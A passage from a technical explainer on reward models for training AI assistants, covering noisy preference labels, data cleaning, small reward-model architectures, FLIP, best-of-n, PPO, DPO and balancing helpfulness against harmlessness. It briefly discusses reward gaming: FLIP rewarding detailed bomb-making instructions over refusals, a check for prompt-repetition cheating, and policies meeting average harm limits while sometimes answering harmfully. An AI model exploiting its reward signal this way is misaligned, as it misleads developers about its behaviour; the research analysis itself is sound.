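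The average gap was also larger for clear choices than for arbitrary ones. It was 9.16 when one reply refused to give out a singer's home address and the other supplied an address, and 0.003 when both replies asked a would-be runner almost the same follow-up question.

As a check on the method, GPT-4 labeled the validation pairs, which the models had not trained on. It agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gaps, 54.4% of pairs with gaps near zero, and only 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the most negative gaps.

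They also split the training data into tenths by average gap and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths made those pairs useful training data. By this measure, roughly a fifth of the labels are misleading and another fifth are almost useless for training. But GPT-4 had cleaned the validation set, so any bias GPT-4 shares with the reward models would raise their measured accuracy.

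Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a much higher estimate in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. Using Cleanlab, a tool for finding suspicious labels, they flagged 39% of HH samples and 48% of SHP samples, compared with 6% for UltraFeedback and 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF. These percentages are probably not comparable. The HH count is 321,600 samples, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so they seem to have treated each reply as a separate example. Since a good reply can lose to a better one and a bad reply can beat a worse one, anyone judging a reply without seeing its rival would often guess its label wrong, even if every label were correct.

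### Why reward models survive so many errors

Reward models trained on the HH data work even with a quarter of the labels in doubt, because random errors shrink the score gaps without reversing them. If 90% of people would prefer reply A, but 20% of the labels are flipped at random, A wins in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the recorded labels. The best-fitting score gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05, but A still scores higher. With enough data, A scores higher at any rate of random flipping below 50%.

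*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) deliberately flipped labels in several datasets and found that reward models were fairly robust to the added noise. As the noise increased, predictions moved towards 50% more quickly on the HH data than on most of the other datasets. The researchers took this as a sign that the HH labels were noisier to begin with.

Real errors are not random, though. If workers regularly prefer confident made-up answers to honest admissions of uncertainty, the model learns that preference, and more data of the same kind reinforces it. Random errors also do more harm when similar pairs are scarce, because there are fewer correct labels to outweigh them.

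Even so, the gain from targeted repairs can be small. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* repaired or removed suspicious HH training pairs and retrained a 9-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose by only 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points on the original test set, but by 3.1 to 3.5 points on the test pairs whose reversed labels the paper had corrected. The original test set therefore understates the benefit of cleaning, because a model is marked wrong when it disagrees with a wrong label.

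### Remove or flip?

A developer who has found a suspicious label can remove the pair or reverse the label. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on the HH data, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. For each method, they trained an 8-billion-parameter assistant on the cleaned data using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without first training a reward model. They then scored the assistant's replies with a separate reward model. The table gives some of the average scores on the HH data, where the assistant trained without cleaning scored 6.00.

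| How the method finds bad labels | Remove the pair | Flip the label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o scores both replies | 6.11 | 5.77 |
| Eight reward models trained on the HH data, lowest average gap | 6.33 | 5.25 |
| Six public reward models, unanimous vote | 6.28 | 6.84 |
| Six public reward models, majority vote | 7.29 | 7.01 |

Five of the methods had one version that removed pairs and another that flipped their labels, and removal scored higher in 16 of the 20 comparisons across the four datasets. Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest score on every dataset. On PKU-SafeRLHF, however, removing the pairs whose labels all six reward models disagreed with cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27. The final judge was also a reward model, so its scores may have been biased toward data that other reward models had selected.

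The flipping method in the second row of the table closely follows that of Wang, Zheng and colleagues, and it did worse than leaving the data unchanged. Flipping reduces errors only when more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. If 30% are wrong, flipping them all leaves 70% wrong. Flipping also cannot help when both replies are bad. Yeh and Li's assistants began by imitating the chosen replies, so after a flip they imitated a reply that a person had rejected. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used flipped labels to train a reward model, which scores replies and does not learn to imitate them.

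However, the evidence against flipping is not conclusive. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the 25% of HH labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores, and an assistant trained on the flipped labels with DPO improved more than one trained on the original labels. Removing suspect examples is safer than flipping their labels when a developer has plenty of data and is unsure how accurate the detection method is.

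### The Skywork-Reward-V2 pipeline

Liu and colleagues applied cleaning on a far larger scale for Skywork-Reward-V2, released in July 2025. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about 1 million pairs:

1. A language model described each pair, noting the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good reply should do. It also wrote a labelling guideline for that pair.
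2. Human annotators checked a small set of pairs against these notes. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but the final decision was theirs. The researchers call these human-checked pairs "gold".
3. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models, which they call "silver", and tested it on the gold pairs.
4. For each gold pair, they searched the unchecked data for similar pairs. They took up to eight if the reward model had judged the gold pair wrongly, and fewer the more confidently it had judged it correctly. A correct prediction made with 70% confidence led to three.
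5. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. The researchers combined the answers into one label, added the results to the silver set and began the next round.

The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. Pairs stayed unchanged if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with their existing labels. Otherwise, language models judged them again, guided by gold examples. The researchers also trained a separate reward model on only the human-checked pairs. A label passed a further check if this model and at least one other judge, either the language models or the main reward model, supported it. About 5 million pairs passed without any new labelling.

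Liu and colleagues tested the effect of this curation on an early version of the data with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model, while adding curated pairs kept raising the average benchmark score. Putting discarded pairs back with their labels reversed raised the score further, which suggests that flipping labels can work when the filter is accurate enough.

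A second experiment covered only the first round and compared three ways of using human annotators. The starting reward model averaged 71.0. When annotators saw just the conversation and the two replies, their labels raised the average by 0.4 points. Adding the notes and guidelines increased the gain to 1.1 points, and the full protocol, with search engines and other tools, increased it to 3.2. Each condition used a different sample of pairs, and models trained on the three samples beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points. Chance could therefore explain the 0.4-point gain, but not the 3.2-point gain.

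Language models working without human examples added only 0.1 points in the same round. The pipeline's value thus seems to come largely from careful human checking, which the language models then extend to more data. In a preliminary run, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on only about 290,000 of the 16 million pairs, less than twice the number in the HH data, already outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

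## How a small reward model is built and trained

Developers start with a language model already trained on ordinary text, because a few hundred thousand preference pairs are far too few to teach a network English. They change the model's last layer to output a score, then train the model on the pairs.

### Replacing the output layer

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Each layer updates the hidden states, and in most chat models a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. GPT-2 large, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 774 million parameters, 36 layers and 1,280 numbers in each hidden state. Its final layer, the language head, converts a hidden state into a score for each of the about 50,000 tokens that could come next.

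Turning it into a reward model takes four steps:

1. Replace the language head with a reward head, which multiplies each of the 1,280 numbers by its own weight and adds up the results. The weights start out random.
2. Join the prompt and one response into a single text, run it through the network, and read the reward head's output at the last token.
3. Do the same for the other response.
4. Compute the Bradley-Terry loss from the gap between the two scores, adjust the parameters to reduce it, and repeat with new pairs.

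The reward model computes the score from the last token's hidden state because only that state can reflect the whole response. A score computed halfway through would miss a dangerous sentence at the end.

The reward head adds only 1,280 parameters to the starting model's 774 million. Nearly all of the finished model's ability to process language therefore comes from the starting model, which is one reason the choice of that model matters.

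### One model for each quality

A developer using the name Ray2333 published two widely used examples, *gpt2-large-helpful-reward_model* and *gpt2-large-harmless-reward_model*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Both start from GPT-2 large. The first was trained on the helpfulness half of the HH data and scores the chosen response higher in 73% of its test pairs. The second was trained on the harmlessness half and does so in 74% of its test pairs.

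Ray2333 used the two models in Rewards-in-Context, a 2024 project on training assistants for several goals at once. With separate scores, a developer can compute

total = w × helpfulness score + (1 − w) × harmlessness score

and change the weight w without retraining either reward model. A single model trained on all the HH data has one fixed balance. The two scores need rescaling first, though. If helpfulness scores typically vary by three points between responses and harmlessness scores by one, equal weights give helpfulness three times the influence.

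The sample code for both models uses the same question, from someone who has just left jail and wants suggestions for the future. In the helpfulness example, the assistant apologises and says it doesn't understand, which deserves a low helpfulness score but isn't harmful. In the harmlessness example, the assistant insults the user and tells them to go back to jail.

According to both model cards (the models' documentation pages), inputs should follow the layout of the HH data, where each user message follows a blank line and the label "Human:", and each response follows a blank line and the label "Assistant:". GPT-2 had no chat training, so these labels are its main cue for where the question ends and the answer begins. Newer chat models mark turns with their own special tokens. The GPT-2 models still score text in that format without showing an error, but the score may be meaningless.

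GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, and the sample code cuts longer inputs to fit, so the score for a long conversation may be based on only part of it.

### Training settings

The table shows three sets of choices. Tanwar and Atanasova trained small models on the HH data. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) used other preference data and mostly trained with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices.

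| | Tanwar and Atanasova | Yang and colleagues, LoRA | Yang and colleagues, all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 124 million to 1.7 billion | 2 and 7 billion | 8 billion |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.000002 |
| Pairs per update | 8 per device | 16 | 512 |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Training pairs | 161,000 (all HH data) | Mainly 40,000 or 400,000 | About 700,000 |

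The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. Tanwar and Atanasova lowered it steadily over the run. On a single graphics card, their settings give about 20,000 updates per pass through the full HH data. They measured accuracy on held-out pairs every 500 updates and kept the most accurate version. Picking the highest of up to 80 noisy measurements slightly inflates the reported accuracy.

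One or two passes over the training data are enough. Yang and colleagues found that the loss on held-out data levelled off during the second pass and did not improve in a third. When training all parameters, they used only one pass because overfitting is more likely. Noisy preference labels are another reason to stop early, since a model that keeps training on the same pairs will eventually memorise the wrong labels.

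### Memory and running costs

Ray2333 stores each GPT-2 model at four bytes per parameter, or about 3.1 gigabytes, but the sample code loads it at two bytes, which halves the memory to about 1.5 gigabytes. Training every parameter usually requires storing the parameter, its gradient and two running averages, each at four bytes. That takes 16 bytes per parameter, or about 12.4 gigabytes, plus memory for each batch's hidden states. A 24-gigabyte GPU should be enough for small batches.

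Pan estimates the computation needed for scoring by counting two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, plus a small extra term. For GPT-2 large, this gives about 1.7 billion operations per token, or 500 billion for a prompt and response totalling 300 tokens. A graphics card that sustains 50 trillion operations per second could score about 100 such pairs per second. It would compute the 96,000 scores in Wang and colleagues' training run in about 16 minutes if the pairs were this short. A 70-billion-parameter reward model would need about a day on the same amount of hardware.

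Smaller models can run without a graphics card. According to its model card, the 184-million-parameter *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model* took 78 minutes to complete RewardBench 2 on an ordinary processor. The benchmark has more than 7,000 responses, so the model scored about 1.5 per second.

Training times are harder to predict. Yang and colleagues needed about 30 hours on one RTX A6000 card to train a 2-billion-parameter model with LoRA on 40,000 pairs. Scaling that time by the number of pairs and parameters suggests 40 to 50 hours for GPT-2 large on the full HH data, and less on a newer card.

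### Keeping the language head

The randomly initialized reward head can disrupt useful patterns that the model learned in its original training. The head's output is a weighted sum of the hidden state, so the first updates push the hidden states along the direction set by its random weights, before the head has learned anything.

Yang and colleagues tested this by comparing a model trained in the usual way with one whose original layers were frozen, so that only a new head learned. With 8,000 training pairs, the frozen model scored 68.8% on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, while the other model scored 65.1%. The two were level on MT-Bench, which also differed from the training data, and the frozen model did worse on data similar to its training data. With 400,000 pairs, the usual method did better on all three. The damage therefore seems to matter mainly when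 preference data are scarce.

Their solution, the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), keeps the language head beside the reward head. Both use the same hidden states, and training minimises

total loss = (1 − α) × Bradley-Terry loss + α × text loss,

text loss = −log σ(β × log π(chosen)).

Here π(chosen) is the probability that the language head gives to the whole chosen response. The text loss falls as this probability rises, so the hidden states have to remain useful for producing text. By default α is 0.01 and β is 0.1.

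Even with such a small α, the text loss has a noticeable effect. Suppose the chosen response has 85 tokens and the log probability averages −2 per token. Then log π(chosen) is −170 and the text loss is about 17, so it adds 0.17 to the total, compared with a Bradley-Terry loss that starts at about 0.69.

The argument for this loss starts with a hypothetical adversarial policy that maximizes reward while staying close to its starting point. The researchers add the maximum value of this policy's objective to the reward model's loss. The optimal policy has a known formula, and substituting it gives the Bradley-Terry loss plus two text losses, one of which favors high probability for the chosen response. But the formula ties the policy's probabilities exactly to the reward scores. GRM instead uses a separate language head that shares only hidden states with the reward head, so the derivation motivates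 the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

With a 2-billion-parameter model, GRM raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 73.4% to 79.8% with 400,000 training pairs and from 70.3% to 78.7% with 40,000. That test has only 221 questions, so the first gain is about 14 questions. The gains on MT-Bench were 2 to 4 points. On the original RewardBench, GRM trained on 400,000 pairs scored 70.8%, compared with 68.2% for the usual method. Averaging three ordinary reward models did equally well there, but it triples the compute needed for training and scoring. GRM's language head isn't needed after training, so scoring takes about as much compute as it does with an ordinary reward model.

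Ray2333 has released a series of these models, including *GRM-Gemma2-2B-sftreg*, whose reward head has two layers instead of the usual one. Standard software may not recognise this head, and if the trained weights fail to load, it could still produce plausible-looking numbers from random weights. The model card warns users to download its custom code and check that the head has loaded properly.

*GRM-Gemma2-2B-rewardmodel-ft* is the same model after further training on a cleaned preference dataset from Skywork. An older pair of releases gives some idea of what the GRM stage adds. *Gemma-2B-rewardmodel-ft*, a chat model trained directly on the Skywork data, scored 80.5 on RewardBench, while a version with a GRM stage in between scored 84.7. That stage also added training data, so the gain can't be attributed to the language head alone.

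### Encoders

Some small reward models start from an encoder, a language model in which each token's hidden state can depend on the text both before and after it. Encoders are poorly suited to generating text from left to right, but reward models don't need to do this.

OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023) is a 435-million-parameter reward model from a project to build an open chat assistant. It uses Microsoft's DeBERTa encoder to score one answer to one question. The score is computed from the output at the first token, which works because every position in an encoder can use the full text. The model's size and training data match those of the reward model that Revel and colleagues studied.

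The model learned from four datasets: the HH data, comparisons of summaries, comparisons of answers written with the help of web search, and synthetic responses to instructions. OpenAssistant's earlier *reward-model-deberta-v3-large* used the same sources without the HH data. According to OpenAssistant, adding the HH data raised accuracy on HH pairs from 55.6% to 69.3%, while accuracy on summaries fell by less than one point. The earlier model's 55.6% is barely above chance, so training on the other comparisons had done little to help it predict preferences in HH conversations. Both versions were nearly perfect on the synthetic pairs, probably because some superficial pattern distinguishes the chosen response.

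TinyRM, by Pan, uses a newer encoder called ModernBERT, with 150 or 400 million parameters. Its input contains a short instruction such as "Which response is safer?", two responses labelled choice 0 and choice 1, and a closing sentence with a blank where the model fills in the number of the better choice. This task is close to the encoder's original training, in which it predicted hidden words, so TinyRM uses the existing language head and has no reward head.

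Pan first tried a conventional scoring head and then a method that labelled every token as belonging to a good or bad response. Both did worse than filling in the blank. Pan reports no figures for the difference, and no tests of the separate effects of the prompt format and the other training choices.

TinyRM is a set of specialist models for chat, safety and reasoning. The chat model learned from the HH data and two smaller sets, the safety model from PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork pairs, and the reasoning model from Skywork pairs alone. Each trained for one pass over its data, with 256 pairs per update. The number of lower layers to freeze was also chosen by a search over settings, which selected 26 of 28 for the 400-million-parameter chat model but only 7 for the safety model. A single model trained on all the data scored about 11 points below the specialists on average, and averaging the specialists'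 parameters did not produce a good general model either.

### Guessing the prompt from the response

Because small chat models are poor judges without special training, Wang and colleagues give them a different task, which is to guess what prompt a response was answering. If the guess resembles the real prompt, the response was probably on topic. Their method, FLIP, works as follows:

1. Give a small language model the response without the prompt, and ask it to infer the instruction most likely to have produced that response.
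2. Convert the real and inferred instructions to lower case, and remove punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".
3. Count the words they share. Precision is the shared fraction of the inferred instruction, and recall is the shared fraction of the real one.
4. Return their harmonic mean, F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), as the reward.

Suppose the real instruction is "List three causes of the French Revolution" and the inferred one is "Give an overview of the French Revolution, focusing on its causes". After step 2, the real instruction has six words, the inferred one has nine, and they share four, so precision is 4/9, recall is 4/6 and the reward is 0.53. For longer conversations, the model also receives the earlier messages as context.

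Word overlap, measured by F1, is crude but performed better than every alternative tested. Across four Qwen3 models, it gave an average accuracy of 37.4%, compared with 36.1% for the best measure based on meaning and 21.0% for asking the small model itself to rate the similarity.

The main test used 13 models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters on four parts of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%.

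| Part of the benchmark | Rate each response | Rank all four | Compare pairs | FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus (staying on topic) | 19.5% | 27.3% | 24.2% | 59.6% |
| Factual accuracy | 16.4% | 19.5% | 20.0% | 27.9% |
| Precise instructions | 12.2% | 18.0% | 17.2% | 23.3% |
| Mathematics | 21.2% | 19.1% | 17.5% | 27.2% |
| Average | 17.3% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 34.5% |

Wang and colleagues summarise this as an average improvement of 79.6%, which is a relative figure. In absolute terms, FLIP gained 13 to 17 percentage points. Most of its lead over chance comes from the focus questions, and it scored within three points of chance on the other three parts.

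The judges' scores were also low because any answer the software could not parse counted as wrong. On valid answers alone, FLIP averaged 40.2% and the best judging method 34.3%. This comparison is imperfect too, because each method is then scored on a different and possibly easier set of questions. Still, FLIP's lead on the focus questions remained about 20 points, while on the other three parts it was at most about two points ahead.

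FLIP can catch some factual errors. If a response names the panda as the animal that symbolises the United States, the model may infer a question about China. But a wrong date in an otherwise sensible history essay would probably not change the inferred instruction.

FLIP also gave useful rewards in training. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model used FLIP to score responses, a 7-billion-parameter assistant's average across five benchmarks rose from 62.3 to 64.6. Training on the same small model's direct ratings raised it to 63.5. The assistant did not appear to learn to cheat FLIP by repeating the prompt in its answers, since full repetition fell from 5.3% of responses to 2.3%.

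FLIP can reward a harmful response more than a refusal. Detailed bomb-making instructions make the original request easy to guess, so they get a high reward, while a brief refusal reveals little about the request and gets a low one. Wang and colleagues left the safety questions out of their test for this reason. They suggest reversing the reward for dangerous requests, but a developer would then need another way to identify those requests.

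Where suitable preference data exist, ordinary training works much better than FLIP. On the same four parts, the 600-million-parameter Skywork reward model averages 62%, compared with 36% for FLIP using a Qwen3 model of the same size. The researchers recommend FLIP mainly for subjects that no trained reward model covers.

### Scoring one response or comparing two

A reward head gives each response its own score, so software can compare or rank scored responses without running the model again. InternLM's 1.8-billion-parameter reward model, trained on 2.4 million pairs, comes with separate functions to score, compare and rank responses. In InternLM's example, a response that answers a question about the assistant's name scores 0.77, and one that says it has no idea scores −2.22.

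TinyRM can only choose between two responses. The table shows how much work each design needs to compare eight responses to one prompt.

| Design | Input | Output | Model calls for eight responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward head (GPT-2 pair, OpenAssistant, GRM, InternLM) | Prompt and one response | Score | 8 |
| TinyRM | Two responses and an instruction | Choice | 7 for a knockout, 28 for every pair |
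| Chat model as a rater | Prompt and one response | Written grade | 8, each generating text |
| Chat model comparing pairs | Prompt and two responses | Written choice | 7 for a knockout, 28 for every pair, each generating text |
| FLIP | One response | Similarity from 0 to 1 | 8, each generating text |

Generating a text answer is slower than using a reward head because the model produces the answer one token at a time, while a reward head needs a single pass. The result of a comparison may also depend on which response comes first, and checking both orders doubles the number of calls.

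A reward model that only compares responses can still label preference pairs for DPO or pick the best of several. Reinforcement learning with PPO or similar algorithms normally needs a score for each response, so Wang and colleagues could test only FLIP and direct ratings in their training runs. A developer could use TinyRM to compare each new response with a fixed reference answer and take the probability of a win as the reward. But once the assistant beats the reference almost every time, all its responses get a reward close to 1, and the algorithm has little to learn from.

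## How reward scores are used to train an assistant

Developers can use a reward model's scores to pick among several responses to a user's request, to choose examples for the assistant to imitate, or to adjust the assistant through reinforcement learning. If helpfulness and harmlessness are scored separately, developers must also decide how much of one to give up for the other.

### Picking the best of several responses

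In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n independent responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This method does not change the policy. With n = 16, each request requires generating and scoring 16 responses.

This procedure still changes which responses users see, and researchers measure the change with KL divergence. For each response from the procedure, they divide its probability under the procedure by its probability under the original policy and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, and it is 0 when nothing has changed.

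To calculate the KL for best-of-n, let u be the chance that a fresh response from the policy would score lower than a given one. For a single response, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, the probability density of u is n × u^(n−1), and this is also the ratio of new to old probability. The logarithm of u averages −1/n for the best of n responses, so

KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

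For n = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.938, or 1.84.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. The calculation assumes that the policy never writes the same response twice. If a policy can only answer yes or no, with equal probability, the KL can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, however large n is. For long responses, the formula is usually close. The error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response, so if no response has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 16 is below 0.0005.

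They also give an upper limit of n/(n + 1) on how often the best of n responses beats a single response from the original policy. Each of the n + 1 independent responses is equally likely to score highest, so the single response scores highest 1/(n + 1) of the time.

| n | KL divergence, at most | Win rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |
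| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |

Going from 16 responses to 64 quadruples the compute and adds about four points to the win rate. The win rate is also based on the reward model's own scores, and people may not prefer the same responses.

### Training on high-scoring responses

Developers can avoid generating n responses to every request by training the policy to imitate its best responses. The policy writes several responses to each training prompt, and developers train it on the one that the reward model scores highest. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta trained Llama 2 partly in this way. Imitation is simpler and more stable than reinforcement learning, but the policy can learn only from responses that it already sometimes writes.

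Another option is to keep every response that scores above some threshold. This works less well because scores for different prompts are not comparable. Picking the best response to each prompt avoids the problem.

### Reinforcement learning with PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters in small steps while the policy keeps writing new responses. Bai and colleagues used it to train Anthropic's assistants. One cycle goes as follows:

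1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each finished response.
3. The software subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, a frozen copy of which stays in memory for comparison.
4. A value estimate, which the policy's network learns alongside its text output, predicts the total reward. The difference between the actual and predicted reward is the advantage.
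5. Training raises the probability of the tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. Once a token's probability has moved about 20% in the intended direction, that batch stops pushing it further.
6. The updated policy writes responses to a new batch of prompts.

The algorithm is called "proximal" because of the limit in step 5, which is often set to 20%. Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their own data and 369,000 written by a language model that was shown about ten human examples at a time.

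With the penalty from step 3, the total reward is

total reward = score − λ × KL,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Bai and colleagues used a λ of 0.001. Their KL typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was less than 0.1 points, or about 17 Elo points. They suspected that they could have left it out. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, used 0.2 for PPO with small reward models, which is 200 times as strong.

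The best possible policy under this total reward has a known formula:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / λ).

With λ at 0.2, a one-point lead in score multiplies a response's odds over another response by e⁵, or about 148. With λ at 0.001, the factor is e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the best possible policy would almost always give the top-scoring response. Real training stops long before that point, and in Anthropic's case the amount of training probably limited the policy far more than the penalty did.

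PPO can move a policy much further than best-of-n sampling. By the formula above, best-of-n would need at least 60,000 responses per prompt to reach a KL of 10. Mistakes in the reward model therefore matter more under PPO, and a later section covers what happens when training exploits them.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a newer variant of PPO, does not use a value estimate. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage depends on how its score compares with the group's average. This suits Bradley-Terry reward models because if the reward model adds the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt, that amount cancels out.

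### DPO, the route without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the formula for the best possible policy to express the score in terms of the policy's own probabilities:

score = λ × log(new probability / old probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so the last term disappears when this score goes into the Bradley-Terry loss:

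loss = −log σ(λ × [log ratio of the chosen response − log ratio of the rejected response]).

Each log ratio compares the response's probability under the new policy with its probability under the old one. Lowering this loss makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, and the developer doesn't have to train or run a second network. The drawback is that standard DPO learns only from responses already in the dataset, whereas PPO uses scores for new responses from the current policy.

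A reward model can supply new preference pairs for DPO. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) tested a method in which the policy writes two responses and the one with the higher weighted score becomes the chosen response. Only the order of the scores affects training, so a difference of 0.01 has the same effect as a difference of 3.

### Weighing helpfulness against harmlessness

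The weighted sum described earlier is the simplest way to combine two scores. Suppose a user asks how to open a locked car without the key. A full answer explains the tools and the technique, while a bare refusal offers no help. A safe partial answer explains how a locksmith or breakdown service can help and what proof of ownership they will want. The table shows invented scores for each response and the totals for different weights w on helpfulness, with 1 − w on harmlessness.

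| | Full answer | Bare refusal | Safe partial answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Harmlessness score | −1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Total, w = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | **1.00** |
| Total, w = 0.9 | **1.65** | −0.70 | 1.00 |
| Total, w = 0.1 | −1.15 | **1.70** | 1.00 |
| Total, w = 0.5, harmlessness scores ten times larger | −6.50 | **9.50** | 5.50 |

The partial answer scores highest for any w between 0.33 and 0.71. In the last row, the developer forgot to rescale the scores, which has the same effect as giving helpfulness a weight of about 0.09, so the refusal scores highest.

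A weighted sum can also miss reasonable compromises. If the partial answer scored 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, it would still be more helpful than the refusal and less harmful than the full answer. But it would never have the highest total under any weighting, because either the refusal or the full answer would always score higher.

Ray2333's two GPT-2 reward models often disagree about which of two responses is better, and in those cases the response that scores higher overall depends on the weight. Lee and colleagues used the models to score responses to HH prompts from a policy that had not been trained on either reward. The models ranked 26% of response pairs in the same order and disagreed on the other 74%.

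Lee and colleagues also trained a policy to follow weights for helpfulness and harmlessness written into the prompt, and the results resemble those in the locked-car example. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the policy listed deer, ducks and other game if all the weight was on helpfulness. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it said it couldn't answer.

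A developer with a single reward model for both helpfulness and harmlessness can adjust the balance between them by changing the mix of training prompts, though there are no separate scores to weight. Some of Anthropic's early models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

### Setting a limit on harm

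A weight sets how much a gain in helpfulness can offset a loss in harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* (2023) instead sets a limit on harm, using a helpfulness reward model and a cost model whose score rises with harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) states the goal as maximizing average helpfulness while keeping average cost at or below a threshold d.

PPO needs a single number to maximise, so training turns the limit into an adjustable penalty:

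objective = helpfulness − k × (cost − d).

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the weight k. When a running average of recent costs is above d, the limit chosen by the developer, k rises and the penalty for harm increases. When the average is below d, k falls, but never below zero.

Because the limit applies to average cost, a policy can meet it even if some responses exceed it. In the locked-car example, if cost is the negative of the harmlessness score and d is 0, the full answer has a cost of 1.5 and the partial answer has a cost of −1.0. A policy that always gives the partial answer meets the limit with a helpfulness of 1.0. A policy that gives the full answer 40% of the time and the partial answer 60% of the time also meets the limit, with an average cost of 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 1.0 = 0. Its average helpfulness is 1.4, so it scores better on the training objective.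 Across many prompts, a policy can also offset harmful responses to some with very safe responses to others.

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Safe RLHF had an average harmlessness score of 1.83 on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, which corresponds to an average cost below zero, but only 68% of its responses counted as harmless. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the finished policy meets even the average limit, and proposes a version with a probabilistic guarantee.

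Setting a limit also requires a scale with a meaningful zero. The cost model has one because its training data labels responses as safe or unsafe. Ray2333's harmlessness model learned only from comparisons, so a developer would first have to find out which scores correspond to acceptable responses.

### Averaging two policies

With a weighted sum, every new weight normally requires another training run. *Rewarded soups* (2023) proposes training one policy for each reward from the same starting point, then averaging their parameters:

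parameters = w × helpful policy + (1 − w) × harmless policy.

Two training runs then cover every value of w, and changing w takes only a moment. Both policies must have the same architecture and starting parameters, or the averages would be meaningless. Even then, parameters halfway between two policies may not produce behaviour halfway between theirs. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, weighted-sum PPO consistently beat averaging, though it needed more than twice the computing time.

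### Rewards-in-Context

Yang and colleagues wanted a single policy that could follow any weighting without reinforcement learning. They used Ray2333's two models as the rewards and Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, as the policy:

1. They scored the responses in the HH data with both reward models, and rescaled each set of scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. They added each response's two scores to its prompt, and trained the policy to write that response given the prompt and the scores. Bad responses were useful too, because the policy learned what low scores look like.
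3. They asked the trained policy for responses with high target scores, collected 20,000, and scored them.
4. They discarded responses that fell in the lowest 70% on both scores, trained the policy on the rest along with some original data, and repeated steps 3 and 4 once.

The filter in step 4 removes only responses that fall outside the top 30% on both scores, so it would keep 51% of responses if the two scores were unrelated. A curt refusal passes if its harmlessness score is in the top 30%, however unhelpful it is. The filter added only slightly to the gains from the extra training.

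To use the finished policy, a developer converts weights for helpfulness and harmlessness into target scores. Any quality with a weight of at least 0.5 gets the maximum target, about 4 standard deviations above the mean, and the other's target decreases linearly with its weight. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, the targets are about 4 and −0.8. Equal weights set both targets to the maximum, though few responses in the data come close to that on both.

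Yang and colleagues tested the policies on 2,000 held-out prompts and plotted average helpfulness against average harmlessness for a range of weights. Rewards-in-Context reached better combinations of the two than either weighted-sum PPO or rewarded soups, and took about a tenth of the computing time that weighted-sum PPO needed at five weights. But the test scores came from the same two GPT-2 models that supplied the training scores, so the experiment shows that the policy learned to produce responses that those models score highly, not that people would find the responses more helpful or less harmful.

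### Later work with the same rewards

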